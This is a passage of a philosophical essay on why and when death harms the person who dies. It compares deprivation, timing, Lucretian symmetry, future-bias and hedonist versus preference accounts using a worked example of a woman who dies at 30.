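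Wareham reports that by 2002 McMahan had conceded that many comparisons are legitimate, and had turned to describing how people choose one. In his account, they tend to pick an alternative that excludes the cause of death, leaves the person's earlier life unchanged, was practically possible, and offers the best future open to them. Wareham objects that this describes how people choose but doesn't show that they choose correctly.

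Someone who has to make a decision can avoid much of this dispute. Suppose doctors could give Mort a drug that would prevent the haemorrhage but leave the cancer. They should compare his dying now with his living ten more days, because they cannot give him fifty years without cancer. McMahan agrees that such comparisons are indispensable for guiding action. But he thinks they do not tell us how much to pity Mort, which he would judge by comparing Mort's death with the fifty years.

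### Goods we were never likely to have

A formula that applies to every event seems to classify too many things as harms. Most people would have had better lives as geniuses, but it is odd to say that not being a genius harms them. Draper gives the example of his failure to find Aladdin's lamp today. Three wishes from an omnipotent genie would have improved his life enormously, so Feldman's formula assigns the failure enormous disvalue, yet nobody would call it a misfortune. Draper says Feldman moves too quickly from "much worse than the alternative" to "a terrible misfortune".

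Nagel had already recognized that a possibility may be too remote for missing it to count as a misfortune. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he asked whether mortality, which is just as normal for humans, could be one for us. He doubted that normality settles the question, because the fact that we all die does not show that living longer would not be good.

Draper's explanation relies on probability. He proposes that, other things being equal, an event is a misfortune for someone if it prevents a large benefit that they were highly likely to receive and, knowing this, hoped for. If unexpected jury duty makes him miss a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with his dearest friends, that is a misfortune, because he was very likely to go. Dropping a winning lottery ticket down a storm drain on the way to collect the prize is also a misfortune, but picking the wrong numbers is not. The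 qualification "other things being equal" allows for cases such as a man who hopes to inherit from his gravely ill aunt and is disappointed when she recovers.

At 30 Ana was very likely to have many more good years, and presumably hoped for them, so her death fits the principle. The death of a very old person usually does not, though Draper also argues that death at almost any age is likely to be a serious evil.

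Wareham objects that RAF pilots in the Battle of Britain were extremely likely to die, yet their deaths were still harms. This is a counterexample to any rule that counts a loss as a misfortune only if the good was likely. But Draper's principle gives a sufficient condition for misfortune, not a necessary one. Draper is inclined to count losing a one-in-three chance of a million dollars as a misfortune, and he also mentions people who are arbitrarily denied goods that most others receive, a group that would include a pilot killed at 22.

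Wareham suggests instead that a fair lottery draw brings benefits of its own, which cancel out the harm of losing. This is hard to believe, because any single loser's share of those benefits can hardly match a jackpot. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a different reply, that missing a good harms us only if it is important for us to have it. Being able to see is important in this way, but genius may not be. The entry then questions whether taking genius away from someone who has it would be harmless. If it would be harmful, the importance of the good cannot be the whole explanation.

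Weighting goods by their probability makes the loss of very unlikely ones negligible, so an evaluator needs no special rule about harm for them. If a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of a prize worth 100 units of welfare, failing to buy it means an expected loss of 0.00001 units, ignoring the ticket's price. A life with the genie's wishes would score very highly, but no available option leads to it.

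### Comparing the futures open to someone

In *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, McClure compares the futures accessible to a person at a given time. Under his future-comparison principle, a future is bad for someone if another accessible future would contain more welfare for them. He treats dying as an empty future with a value of 0. Ana had an accessible future worth 40, so dying was bad for her. Both futures follow the same thirty years, so comparing them gives the same difference as subtracting 24 from 64.

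Under a strengthened version of the principle, a future is bad for someone if and only if a better one is accessible. Death is therefore not bad for a person if all their other accessible futures would be worse than nothing. Staying alive would be bad for them, because death would be better.

The principle has the odd consequence that a future worth 39.9 would be bad for Ana if she could have had one worth 40. McClure accepts this, but adds that badness comes in degrees, so the slightly poorer future is hardly bad and dying is very bad. He gives the example of a brilliant young academic whose senior colleague stops her from taking up a prestigious fellowship. This is bad for her even if her career still goes well, though not as bad as dying in a bicycle accident on the way to work.

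Much depends on which futures count as accessible. McClure does not require them to obey the laws of nature, so the problem of Aladdin's lamp may return. Also, a single better future is not enough to show that someone would do better to live. Suppose that without the haemorrhage Mort has a 1 per cent chance of a remission worth 40 units and a 99 per cent chance of ten agonising days worth −1 in total. McClure's principle implies that dying is bad for Mort, because the remission is accessible. But the expected value of living on is 0.40 − 0.99 = −0.59, so dying now has the higher expected value. McClure notes that several alternatives would need to be weighted, but does not say how.

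### What the evaluator should write down

An evaluator using the deprivation account should record what they assume would have happened if the person had not died then, how probable each resulting future was, and how much welfare it would have contained. McMahan would also give less weight to goods to which the person's present self has only weak psychological ties, but this makes little difference for an adult like Ana.

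Suppose a blood clot kills Ana, and the evaluator assumes that a doctor would otherwise have dissolved it the evening before. The standard case stipulates that she would have lived to 80, but a real evaluator would have to estimate, perhaps like this:

| Future after treatment | Probability | Welfare after 30 | Probability × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives to 80 in good health | 0.85 | 40 | 34 |
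| Dies of another illness at 50 | 0.10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Lives to 80 with lasting damage, at −0.1 a year | 0.05 | −5 | −0.25 |

The expected harm of her death is 35.35 units. If the evaluator had assumed that the clot never formed, the comparison would include no lasting damage, and moving that 5 per cent to the first row would raise the expected harm to 37.6 units.

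## Saying when the harm happens, and why the time before birth seems different

Subtracting one lifetime total from another shows that Ana lost 40 units by dying at 30, but not when she was worse off. Most harms make someone worse off during a particular period. Someone who breaks a leg, for example, is worse off from the fall until the bone heals. But Ana was faring well until she died, and afterwards she no longer existed to fare badly. McClure sets out the resulting argument, taken from a 2004 article by Bradley: whatever is bad for people is bad for them at some time; there is no time at which dying is bad for them; so dying is not bad for them.

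The first premise is attractive because a harm that occurs at no time seems not to occur at all. If a doctor told you that a pill had harmed you, but not at any time in the past, present or future, you would probably conclude that the pill was harmless. Defenders of the harm thesis must either identify a time at which death makes people worse off or explain why they don't need one.

### Before death, or at the moment of death

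According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Pitcher suggested in 1984 that a death can thwart a desire the person had months earlier. If so, death may harm people while they are still alive. Suppose that at 29 Ana wants to write a novel, but she dies before 40, when she would have finished it. On this view, she is already worse off at 29 than she would have been if she were going to live longer.

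Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, makes two objections. First, he quotes David Velleman's observation that we don't think a hard childhood was less hard because the child's hopes later came true, although we may think the adult's success made up for it. Second, he imagines Luna, who would have developed a deep love of poetry if she had lived. Missing this seems to be part of what makes her death bad, but her death thwarted no desire for it, since she never had one. Hedonists can't use Pitcher's answer either, because it relies on the preference account.

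McClure's own answer is that dying is bad for people at the instant before they die, because the value of an instant depends partly on the future that follows it. Hedonists can accept this answer, but Ana's last instant asleep felt exactly as it would have if she had woken the next morning, so it is hard to see how she was worse off during it.

Julian Lamont dates the harm to the moment when some event ensures that we will not keep or obtain a good that was otherwise available. Death may itself be such an event, and then the harm happens at death. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with catching flu. If you catch it on Monday, the infection may ensure that you will be ill on Thursday, but it doesn't make you worse off on Monday, while you still feel fine.

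### After death

The flu example suggests that death makes people worse off later, when they would have been enjoying what they lost. The guest under anaesthetic is worse off during the party, not when the drug is given. Bradley (2009) therefore argues in *Well-being and death* that a death is bad for its victim at all the later times when the victim would have been living well.

According to a review of his book *Well-being and Death* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calculates the harm by taking the value of a period in someone's actual life and subtracting the value it would have had without the event. The reviewer imagines refusing to move to Tahiti and then having fifteen unpleasant years. Moving would have brought fourteen pleasant years and then an extremely unpleasant one. Refusing was therefore bad for the reviewer during the first fourteen years and good during the last.

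If a year of being dead is worth 0 to Ana, her death has a value of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for her in each of the fifty missing years. These add up to −40, the same total we get by comparing whole lives.

One difficulty is that there is no Ana at 45 to be worse off. Pointing to her corpse does not help, since it can rot away long before the years she lost are over. Some philosophers reply that past and future things are as real as present ones, so perhaps Ana can lack joy fifteen years after her death. But a shoe also lacks joy without being badly off, so lacking joy is not enough to show that Ana is badly off.

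### Zero welfare, or no welfare level at all

Bradley's calculation requires the dead to have a welfare level of zero, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that they have no welfare level at all. On its account, a person is at zero if they are capable of having good or bad things but have neither, or have both in equal amounts. A corpse, like a bag of concrete, lacks this capacity, so it has no welfare level.

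Bradley replies that people can be at zero simply by lacking anything good or bad, and adds, in a remark Bramble quotes, that non-existent objects can lack properties. In *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, Feit (2015) also holds that the harm occurs after death, and answers the objection that we cannot assign the dead any level, even zero.

Bramble tests Bradley's view with the case of Rip, who has a splendid childhood and a splendid adulthood separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. Suppose Rip has thirty years at 0.8 units, a hundred years unconscious and then thirty more years at 0.8. If the unconscious years count as zeros, his average is 48 ÷ 160 = 0.3. If they have no level, his average is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Bramble thinks Rip's average was clearly high, so the unconscious years should not count. He compares welfare to the volume of a radio, where turning the dial to zero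 leaves no sound rather than a sound with a volume of zero.

Bramble concludes that nobody, living or dead, can have a well-being level of zero. This goes too far, because a person whose pleasures and pains exactly cancel still has experiences to measure. But the example of Rip supports the narrower claim that someone with no experiences has no level of well-being, at least if only experiences are good or bad for people.

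Someone writing a utility function has to either score the time after death as zero or leave it blank, but the choice often makes no difference. Ana's lifetime total is 24 units whether we add fifty zeros or nothing, so her loss is 40 either way. Health economists can therefore score being dead as zero without claiming that the dead have a neutral level of wellbeing.

An average, unlike a total, depends on whether the dead count as zero or are left out. Suppose Ana is at 0.8 units a year and her only neighbour is at 0.4, so the average is 0.6. If the neighbour dies and counts as zero, the average falls to 0.4. If the neighbour is left out, it rises to 0.8. A function based only on the average among the living would therefore treat the neighbour's death as an improvement, although the neighbour lost years worth living. Adding up whole lives avoids this result without assigning a level to the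 dead.

### At an indefinite time, or at no time

Nagel and Silverstein suggested that death harms us at no determinate time. Lamont objected that this would mean some events happen at no particular time. William Grey replied that Nagel meant a period with blurred edges, like the onset of baldness. But even a blurred period must fall before, during or after death, unless it lasts forever. Grey places the harm after death, so he still has to explain how Ana can be worse off when she no longer exists.

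Feldman denied that the harm of death must happen at a particular time. He held that if a death is bad for someone, that is a timeless truth, like the truth that 6 is less than 7. In Ana's case, it is the truth that 24 units of lifetime welfare are less than 64. Jens Johansson later gave the name atemporalism to the view that death is bad for the person who dies but not at any time.

Bradley objects that this makes death a different kind of harm from illness or injury, which are bad because they make us worse off at particular times. We might then be unable to say whether a given injury is worse than a given death. Bramble's solution is to judge injuries, too, by their effect on the whole life. If someone with a bad knee loses 0.1 units a year for twenty years, they lose 2 units in total, which we can compare directly with Ana's 40.

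Bramble also holds that one more short, mild headache makes no difference to lifetime welfare, so no number of them could be worse than a premature death. His solution to the timing puzzle does not depend on that claim, because someone who calculates lifetime welfare by adding up moments can count every headache and still hold that the harm of death occurs at no particular time. Leaving the harm without a date seems the best answer for an evaluator, because it works with any theory of welfare and does not require Ana to be worse off at 45.

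### Lucretius's mirror

Comparing whole lives creates another difficulty, because a life could be longer by starting earlier as well as by ending later. Lucretius asked his readers to look back at the endless time before they were born, which was nothing to them. He called that time a mirror in which nature shows us the time after our death.

This may reassure someone who fears being dead, but not someone who objects to losing good years. Modern philosophers have therefore developed a version about the length of life, although according to *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death* (2001), Lucretius did not put the argument that way. If Ana had been born ten years earlier and still died on the same night, she would have lived ten more years, so at 0.8 units a year, being born later deprived her of 8 units. Yet people who hate the thought of dying ten years early rarely mind that they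 weren't born ten years earlier.

Part of the explanation may be that people who imagine an earlier birth move the whole life back, including its end, which would make Ana's life earlier without making it longer. But even when we hold the date of death fixed, most of us feel much less regret about the missing years at the beginning.

### Could Ana have been born earlier?

Nagel replied that Ana could have died later than she did, but that anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. *Two Ancient and Unpersuasive Arguments About Death* (Blog of the APA, 2018) says that a person could have been born minutes or hours earlier, but that it is doubtful the same person could have lived at the time of Socrates or Shakespeare.

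Frozen embryos are a problem for this reply. Suppose a clinic stored an embryo for ten years before implanting it, and the embryo became Ana. The clinic could have implanted the same embryo at once, and it is hard to deny that the child would have been Ana. Yet we would not expect her to mourn those ten years as she would mourn ten years lost to an early death.

Other philosophers answer that we care about a particular biography, with its friends, work and memories. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?* (2020) asks how its author could have met his wife before she was born. He can easily imagine his present life continuing past tomorrow, but a life that started much earlier would contain different people and events. *Death, asymmetry and the psychological self* objects that this may explain why a few philosophers have different attitudes to birth and death, but not why most people do, because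 most people have never considered which changes their biography could survive.

McClure points out that at any moment many futures are open to us but only one past, which is why his principle about accessible futures does not apply to birth. But on the deprivation account we compare Ana's whole life with a longer one that began earlier, and his point does not show what to conclude from that comparison.

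### The bias toward the future

Parfit's explanation starts from a hospital case. You wake up unsure whether you have had an operation. The surgery is agonising, patients must stay awake for it, and a drug makes them forget it afterwards. A nurse tells you that you either had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow. Parfit thought people would hope they had already had the ten hours, even though their lives would then contain nine more hours of pain.

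Anthony Brueckner and Fischer applied the same idea to pleasure. Timmerman's *Is Temporal Bias Key to Justifying Fischer's Asymmetry?* quotes a version in which a drug gives you an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You would rather learn that you will take it tomorrow than that you took it yesterday. Brueckner and Fischer argue that death is bad because it deprives us of pleasures that it is rational to care about during our lives. A late birth, they argue, deprives us only of pleasures that would now be past, which it is not rational to care about.

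*New Reflections on the Mirror* objects that a late birth can also deprive us of future pleasures. If Ana had been born ten years earlier, she might by now have built a career that she would enjoy for years to come. But the main question about Brueckner and Fischer's answer is whether we really care so little about past pleasures, and whether we would be right to.

### What the experiments found

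In 2008 the psychologists Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson asked people to set fair pay for boring data entry. People asked for 60 per cent more for work they had yet to do than for work they had already done. When they set a stranger's pay, the timing made no difference.

Greene, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, tested a wider range of cases on 813 people in the United States. Each participant read about an astronaut, who was either themselves or a man called Freddie. In some versions, the astronaut could not remember whether a meal, either a favourite or a hated one, had come yesterday or would come tomorrow. Other versions involved an award or the release of embarrassing photographs back on Earth, which the astronaut would never hear about. Participants rated their preferences from 1 to 7, and the researchers coded the ratings so that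 scores above 4 indicated a bias toward the future.

The average was 5.76 for people's own meals, 4.87 for Freddie's meals, and 4.15 for people's own awards and photographs. Most participants did not prefer an award to be in the future. A repeat with 353 people also found the bias for Freddie's meals. If the goods we lose by dying include achievements as well as pleasures, the bias explains only part of our attitude to death.

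The bias also has limits. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes later studies by Greene's group, in which people preferred a past bad event to a future one only a tenth as bad. They also preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as great, but not to one ten times as great. Someone who gave past pleasures no weight would always choose the future pleasure.

Memory complicates these results, since remembering a past pain can hurt. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, asked 325 adults to compare one hour of painful treatment they would remember with ten hours they would forget for good. Some imagined the treatment was over, and others imagined it was still to come. Some said which news they hoped to hear, and others said which patient they would rather be.

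| Treatment | Question | People | Preferred the ten forgotten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still to come | News they hoped for | 79 | 14% |
| Still to come | Patient they would rather be | 84 | 10% |
| Already over | News they hoped for | 81 | 41% |
| Already over | Patient they would rather be | 81 | 27% |

People cared less about the length of the pain when it was over. But someone who cared only about the future should always have preferred the ten forgotten hours in the past, because only the remembered hour could still hurt. In a second experiment, 89 people imagined that the treatment was over and were allowed to answer that they had no preference. Forty-two hoped for the remembered hour, 29 for the ten forgotten hours, and 18 had no preference. Many people therefore give weight to past pain, even pain they will never remember.

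### Whether the bias is rational

People's preferences about meals and pain give Brueckner and Fischer some support, because they suggest that a general bias could explain our different attitudes to birth and death. But their answer also requires the bias to be rational, and the fact that most people have it does not prove that it is. Many people, for example, mistakenly expect a fair coin to land tails after a run of heads.

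Latham, Miller and Norton (2020), in *Future Bias in Action*, surveyed 1,462 people and found less future bias when participants imagined being able to affect their own past experiences. The bias was still substantial in those cases, and participants thought their preferences were correct. This is evidence about what people believe is rational, but they could be mistaken about that too, so their approval doesn't settle whether the bias is rational either.

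The data do weaken one argument that the bias is irrational. Greene's participants showed it when thinking about Freddie, whereas some philosophers had called it arbitrary because they assumed that it disappears when we think about other people. A different challenge to its rationality comes from near bias, the preference for having pleasures sooner, which many philosophers consider irrational. Miller, Latham and Norton found that we cannot assume the two biases are independent, so we have reason to doubt that only one of them is rational.

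Fischer defends the bias on evolutionary grounds. Creatures that care especially about the future are better at finding opportunities and avoiding dangers, and he thinks we could not switch the bias off whenever it served no purpose. Timmerman replies that what helps a creature reproduce may be bad for it, as when a male praying mantis dies after mating. He adds that a useful attitude may be inaccurate. Someone might benefit from hypnotising themselves into a false belief, but the benefit would not be evidence that the belief was true.

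In *Lucretian Puzzles*, Rabenberg (2021) offers a justification that does not require the bias to be rational. He notes that we have strong evidence of when our lives began. Someone who hoped they had already lived decades longer than they thought would be hoping to be badly wrong about their own life, and we usually have good reason not to hope for that. Hoping for a long future involves no such mistake. This explains a difference in our hopes about our actual lives, but it does not show that an earlier birth would have been no better for Ana.

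A utility function that scores whole lives should leave out the bias toward the future. If on Monday you could choose between ten hours of surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, you would choose the one hour. By Wednesday you might wish you had chosen the ten, because they would now be over. Neither possible life has become better or worse since Monday, so its score should not change. Parfit thought the bias was unfortunate, because without it people near the end of life could take more comfort in past pleasures.

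An evaluator without the bias can accept that Ana's late birth deprived her of 8 units, provided she could have been born earlier. Timmerman agrees that such losses can be as bad as losses through death. But he thinks we should concentrate on the future when deciding what to do, because we can still affect it. Ana could have gained fifty more years by having a check-up at 29, but she could not have done anything to be born earlier.

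The preference account gives another reason to treat the two losses differently. Ana's death prevented her from carrying out the plans she had at 30. Her late birth could not interrupt any plans, because she had none before she existed.

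## Counting lost pleasure, thwarted preferences, or both

Ana's plans matter in themselves on the preference account, but a hedonist does not count them separately. Both accounts allow a comparison between her actual life and the longer one, but they require different facts. One version of the preference account gives a much smaller loss than 40 units.

### Ana's death on each account

A hedonist estimates how much pleasure and pain the missing years would have held. Suppose Ana would have had 1.1 units of pleasure and 0.3 units of pain a year. Over fifty years that makes 55 units of pleasure and 15 of pain, so she lost a net 40 units. Bradley, a hedonist, could accept this calculation. On this view, Ana's wishes, such as her wish to write a novel, matter only because of the enjoyment or disappointment they would have brought her.

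A preference theorist has to list Ana's desires, estimate how strong each one was, and judge whether it would have come true. The theorist must also decide whether to list only the desires Ana had when she died or also those she would have formed later. Suppose the desires she had at 30 would have brought her 16 units of fulfilment, 10 for finishing the novel and 6 for seeing her sister's children grow up. Another 24 units would have come from later desires, such as wanting a child at 35 and wanting to restore an old house at 50.

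| Account | What the evaluator counts | Harm in units |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 55 units of pleasure minus 15 of pain | 40 |
| Present preferences | Fulfilment of desires Ana had at 30 | 16 |
| Lifetime preferences | Fulfilment of those desires and later ones | 40 |

Only the lifetime version resembles the deprivation account in making Ana's death worse the more good years she would have had. It subtracts the fulfilment in her actual life from the fulfilment in the life she would have had. If she would have lived to 100 and gone on forming and fulfilling new desires at the same rate, the lifetime figure would rise from 40 to 56. The present version would still give 16, because at 30 she wanted nothing in particular from those last twenty years.

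The figures for hedonism and lifetime preferences match only because of how the example is set up. They differ whenever someone gets pleasure without having her preferences fulfilled, or the reverse. Suppose that, had she lived, Ana would have finished her novel and her relatives would have secretly bought every copy. A hedonist would count all of her delight at believing she had found readers. A preference theorist would count her desire for readers as thwarted, even though she would never have known.

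The preference theorist also has to decide how bad a thwarted desire is. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what the corresponding bad is if satisfying desires is good. If an unfulfilled desire counts as zero, Ana loses 10 units by dying before she finishes the novel. If a thwarted desire is as bad as a fulfilled one is good, she ends at −10 instead of +10 and loses 20. Applying that rule to everything she wanted at 30 raises the harm to 32 units on the present version and 56 on the lifetime version.

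### Categorical and conditional desires

The Epicurean sage's wish for tranquillity is what Williams called a conditional desire. Ana might likewise want a dentist to treat her toothache if she will be alive tomorrow, but she would hardly stay alive for the treatment. Williams called a desire categorical if it gives its holder a reason to go on living, as Ana's wish to finish her novel does. He argued that people who want something have a reason to resist whatever would stop them from getting it, and that death would stop them from getting much of what they want.

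Bradley and the philosopher Kris McDaniel explain why death does not thwart conditional desires by comparing them with conditional bets. If two people bet on a horse on the condition that it rains, and it stays dry, the bet is off and neither wins or loses. They hold that every desire has an object and a condition. The object of Ana's desire is relief from toothache and its condition is that she is alive, so her death cancels the desire without thwarting it.

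*Theorizing about Desire* (2008) uses conditions on desires to explain why people lose nothing when they outgrow a childhood ambition. A child who wants to become a firefighter takes it for granted that he will still want this as an adult. If he comes to prefer teaching, the condition fails, and he is no worse off for never becoming a firefighter. The philosopher Liz Harman suggests instead that the child's desire is unconditional and that he hasn't thought it through, but her suggestion leaves us without this explanation.

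The explanation could also cause trouble for the preference account. Ana presumably wants to finish her novel only if she goes on wanting to, and once she is dead she no longer wants anything. An Epicurean could therefore argue that death cancels her plans just as it cancels her wish for a dentist. One reply is that her desire to finish the novel depends only on her not changing her mind, and dying is not changing one's mind. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) takes a different approach to desires that depend on their own persistence, arguing that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction and that separating them removes a main reason for adopting more radical theories of desire.

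McDaniel and Bradley also wrote an essay on Williams, "Death and Desires". According to Soifer's (2017) review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, they argue that "categorical desire" can be interpreted in many ways, but that no interpretation is as useful as Williams thought for understanding why death is bad or why killing is wrong.

In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (1992), McMahan gives the example of someone who wants justice in El Salvador whether or not they will be alive to see it. This desire is not conditional on being alive. But if the person can do nothing to bring justice about, the desire gives them no reason to stay alive, so it is not categorical either. An evaluator who counts every desire that isn't conditional on being alive will therefore include some that death does not affect. An evaluator who counts only desires that give a reason to live still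 has to explain why some desires do and others don't. The natural explanation is that some desires give a reason to live because they are for things that would make the future good, but then the good future seems to matter more than the desire.

### McMahan's argument

McMahan assumes that, other things being equal, a killing is more seriously wrong the worse the death is for the victim, though he allows that other things matter too, such as whether the killer violated the victim's autonomy. He then asks whether preferences could fully explain why death is bad. On the account he tests, a death is bad for people because it prevents the satisfaction of their categorical desires about how their own lives should go. There must be a reasonable expectation that those desires would otherwise have been satisfied. If Ana would never have finished her novel anyway, not finishing it is a misfortune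 for her, but her death did not cause it.

McMahan first considers a version of Epicurus's objection, that death eliminates Ana's desires rather than thwarting them, and a desire that no longer exists cannot go unfulfilled. He replies that eliminating a conditional desire is harmless, because all that matters is that it is not thwarted, but a categorical desire has to be satisfied. If a blow to the head erased Ana's wish to write and she lived on, she would have lost something, unless she had regarded the wish as unworthy and wanted to be rid of it. McMahan infers that erasing the wish is also bad when Ana dies, since an unsatisfied desire can be bad for someone who is not conscious of it. Epicureans will still object that nobody is left to be worse off after Ana dies, which is part of the general dispute about whether a victim has to exist.

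McMahan's main objection is that people also lose goods they do not yet want. Infants and animals cannot want most of what their futures would hold, but adults can also fail to want a future good, either because they have never thought of it or because they foresee it and are indifferent. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything had before. Most of what a teenager loses by dying may be goods the teenager does not yet want, since few teenagers care much about the pleasures of middle age.

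One could add to the account that death is also bad because it prevents people from forming and satisfying future desires. McMahan replies that never existing prevents even more desires from being formed and satisfied, so it would usually be worse than dying, which is hard to believe. A defender can avoid that result by counting only the future desires of individuals who already exist. McMahan thinks this revision is no improvement on the simpler claim that death deprives people of goods they would later have valued. He regards the loss of those goods as more basic than the loss of the chance to want them.

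The extension is also hard to apply to a teenager who rejects his future self. Suppose a boy of 17 despises everything he will care about at 50 and would rather die young than become that man, though he does not want to die now. A theory based only on preferences would have to let desires he has not yet formed override one he already has. McMahan thinks the boy would still lose something by dying, because at 50 he would have been glad to have the things he now despises. A preference theorist who scores whole lives can agree, but only by giving the teenager's present opinion no special authority.

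McMahan next considers counting lost future goods and ignoring desires. He rejects this because it implies that a newborn's death is worse than a teenager's, so he discounts future goods when a person's psychological ties to their future are weak. He then argues that desires should still affect the size of the loss. He thinks someone who wanted most of what their future held loses more than someone who was indifferent but would have come to value it, even if their futures are equally good and their ties to them equally strong. A hedonist has to deny this, perhaps by suggesting that we cannot help picturing the future someone longed for as more enjoyable.

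In McMahan's ranking, the loss of a good is worst if the victim wanted it at death and would still have wanted it when it arrived. It is less bad if the victim didn't want it at death but would have come to want it later, and less bad still if the victim wanted it at death but would have stopped caring about it by the time it arrived.

Death can also make past effort pointless. McMahan quotes the philosopher Michael Lockwood, who compares the preparations of someone who dies young to roads that lead nowhere. If Ana had given up her evenings for three years to learn to write, her death would make that sacrifice futile. According to another review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nussbaum now holds a related view, that most deaths are bad because they interrupt projects people cherish and so change the shape of their lives.

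McMahan's last addition is the wish to go on living. In most people this wish rests on more particular desires, such as wanting to see their children grow up. But someone with almost nothing to live for may still want to live, and McMahan thinks this desire alone makes death somewhat bad for them.

McMahan gives no numbers, but we can illustrate how the parts might combine. Ana's ties to her later self are strong, so her 40 units need no discount. Suppose we give the 16 units she already wanted a quarter more weight, which makes them 20, and leave the other 24 as they are. If we then add 2 units for wasted effort and 1 for her wish to live, the harm comes to 47 units.

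A hedonist cannot accept the extra 7 units, because the original 40 already include all the pleasure Ana lost. A preference theorist who accepted all 7 would count some desires twice. The additions make sense only for someone who thinks that pleasures or other goods matter in themselves and that fulfilling desires does too.

### Why adding up fulfilled desires can mislead

The lifetime version adds up fulfilled desires, and Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows how counting every one in favour of a life can go wrong. McMahan proposes counting thwarted conditional desires as losses but not counting fulfilled ones as gains. An addict then gains nothing by getting the drug each morning but is worse off without it.

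Suppose 10 of Ana's 40 units would have come from hot baths, good dinners and other things she would want only if she were going to be alive. McMahan's rule excludes those 10 and leaves 30. A hedonist would count all 40, because the baths and dinners would have been pleasant. The hedonist's answer seems better, since an evening of small comforts seems to improve a life even if nobody would stay alive for it.

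McMahan accepts another of Parfit's examples as a real difficulty. Suppose Ana could have either fifty years with 0.8 units of net fulfilment a year, or five thousand years with 0.01, where each day brings barely more fulfilment than frustration. The sums are 40 and 50, so the second future scores higher, yet Ana might much prefer the first. McMahan concludes that her preference between whole futures is often a better measure of their value than the sum of the desires each would fulfil. He adds that such preferences can be distorted or irrational, so they are not always reliable.

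### Four cases that separate the accounts

Tomas is 30 and severely depressed. He wants nothing from the future, but he would have recovered within a year and then had forty-nine good years. If he dies in his sleep tonight, a hedonist who scores the year of illness at −0.5 puts the harm at 39.2 − 0.5 = 38.7 units. The lifetime preference account can give a similar figure. The version that counts only present preferences gives zero. That is much less credible, because it implies that a friend who kept Tomas alive until he recovered would not have saved him from anything bad.

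Christopher Belshaw, a defender of actual desires, allows that death can be bad for many living things. But according to a review of *Immortality and the Philosophy of Death*, he thinks this badness is important only if the victim is a person who has lost a good life and actually wanted to continue it. He could therefore grant that Tomas's death is bad for him while denying that this matters much. But Tomas's illness is the reason he does not want his future, and it would not have made the good years ahead any less good.

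McMahan's own case supports the opposite conclusion. He compares a man who wants to live so that he can raise his children and finish a book with a very old and infirm man who is terrified of nonexistence. Both want equally strongly to go on living, but the old man's future may contain more bad than good. If the strength of that wish determined the harm, their deaths would be equally bad. McMahan rejects this, and the preference account does worse than hedonism at explaining the size of the harm. Its defenders can reply by counting particular desires as well as the wish to live, since the father has far more desires that would have been fulfilled if he had lived.

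Hedonism also has the awkward consequence that if the old man would have had five more years at −0.2 units each, his death benefits him by 1 unit, however desperately he wanted to live. Hedonists can answer that killing him would still be wrong, even though his death would be good for him. On McMahan's view, the man's wish to live has some weight, but not enough to make the death very bad.

A view based only on categorical desires has the opposite difficulty. Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, objects that it cannot explain cases where preventing someone from continuing to exist is good for them. A death that thwarts no categorical desires would count as neither good nor bad for the person, however terrible the future it prevented.

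False beliefs cause trouble for both accounts. A laboratory mixes up Irene's test results, so she believes she has only weeks to live and gives up all her plans. That night she dies of an unrelated cause, although she would otherwise have had forty good years. If we count only the desires she actually had, she lost almost nothing, which is again the less credible verdict. Defenders can instead count what people would want if they knew the facts. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who holds that what counts is the attitude people would have towards something if they fully represented it to themselves.

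This works for Irene, who would want those forty years if she knew about the mix-up. It works less well for McMahan's reluctant parents, who might have stayed indifferent until the child arrived, however much they reflected. A defender could say that they had not fully represented parenthood until then. But if fully representing a good requires having lived with it, the theory is no longer about the desires people have at death.

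A case involving a different false belief counts against hedonism. A father wants to live until his missing son comes home. The son drowned years ago, nobody will ever find out, and the father's hope makes him happy every day. If the father dies, a hedonist counts all the happiness that hope would have given him. A preference theorist counts nothing for the reunion, because it would never have happened. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will find the hedonist's verdict less credible. Hedonists can reply that the father really was happy, and that we may be imagining him learning the truth, which never happens in this case.

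In the last case, a killer secretly gives Ana a drug that removes her wish to live and all her plans, then painlessly kills her an hour later. The drug would have worn off by morning. On the present version, the killing does her no harm because it thwarts no desire. This is the least credible verdict of the four, because it means that a killer can make a murder harmless by first removing the victim's desires. A hedonist and a lifetime preference theorist both still count 40 units.

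A defender can say that the drug did the harm. McMahan agrees that eliminating a categorical desire is bad for someone who survives, but a drug that wears off by morning would have harmed Ana very little by itself. The defender could treat the drug and the killing as a single act that keeps her desires from being fulfilled, but that would not help if an unrelated illness had removed her desires an hour before the killer arrived. Saying that Ana had wanted to keep her desires would not help either because, as McMahan notes in discussing death, whatever eliminates someone's desires can eliminate that one too.

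Timmerman raises a similar problem about resuscitation. Suppose someone has died a bad death and a doctor could revive them but does not. According to Timmerman, a view based on categorical desires implies that this omission is not bad for the patient, presumably because the dead have no desires left to thwart. The deprivation account counts the years that revival would have given them as a loss.

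Voorhoeve's sages give up such desires deliberately. Luper accepts the preference account but, according to Soifer, argues that nobody can escape the harm of death this way without defeating their own purpose.

### Counting only suffering

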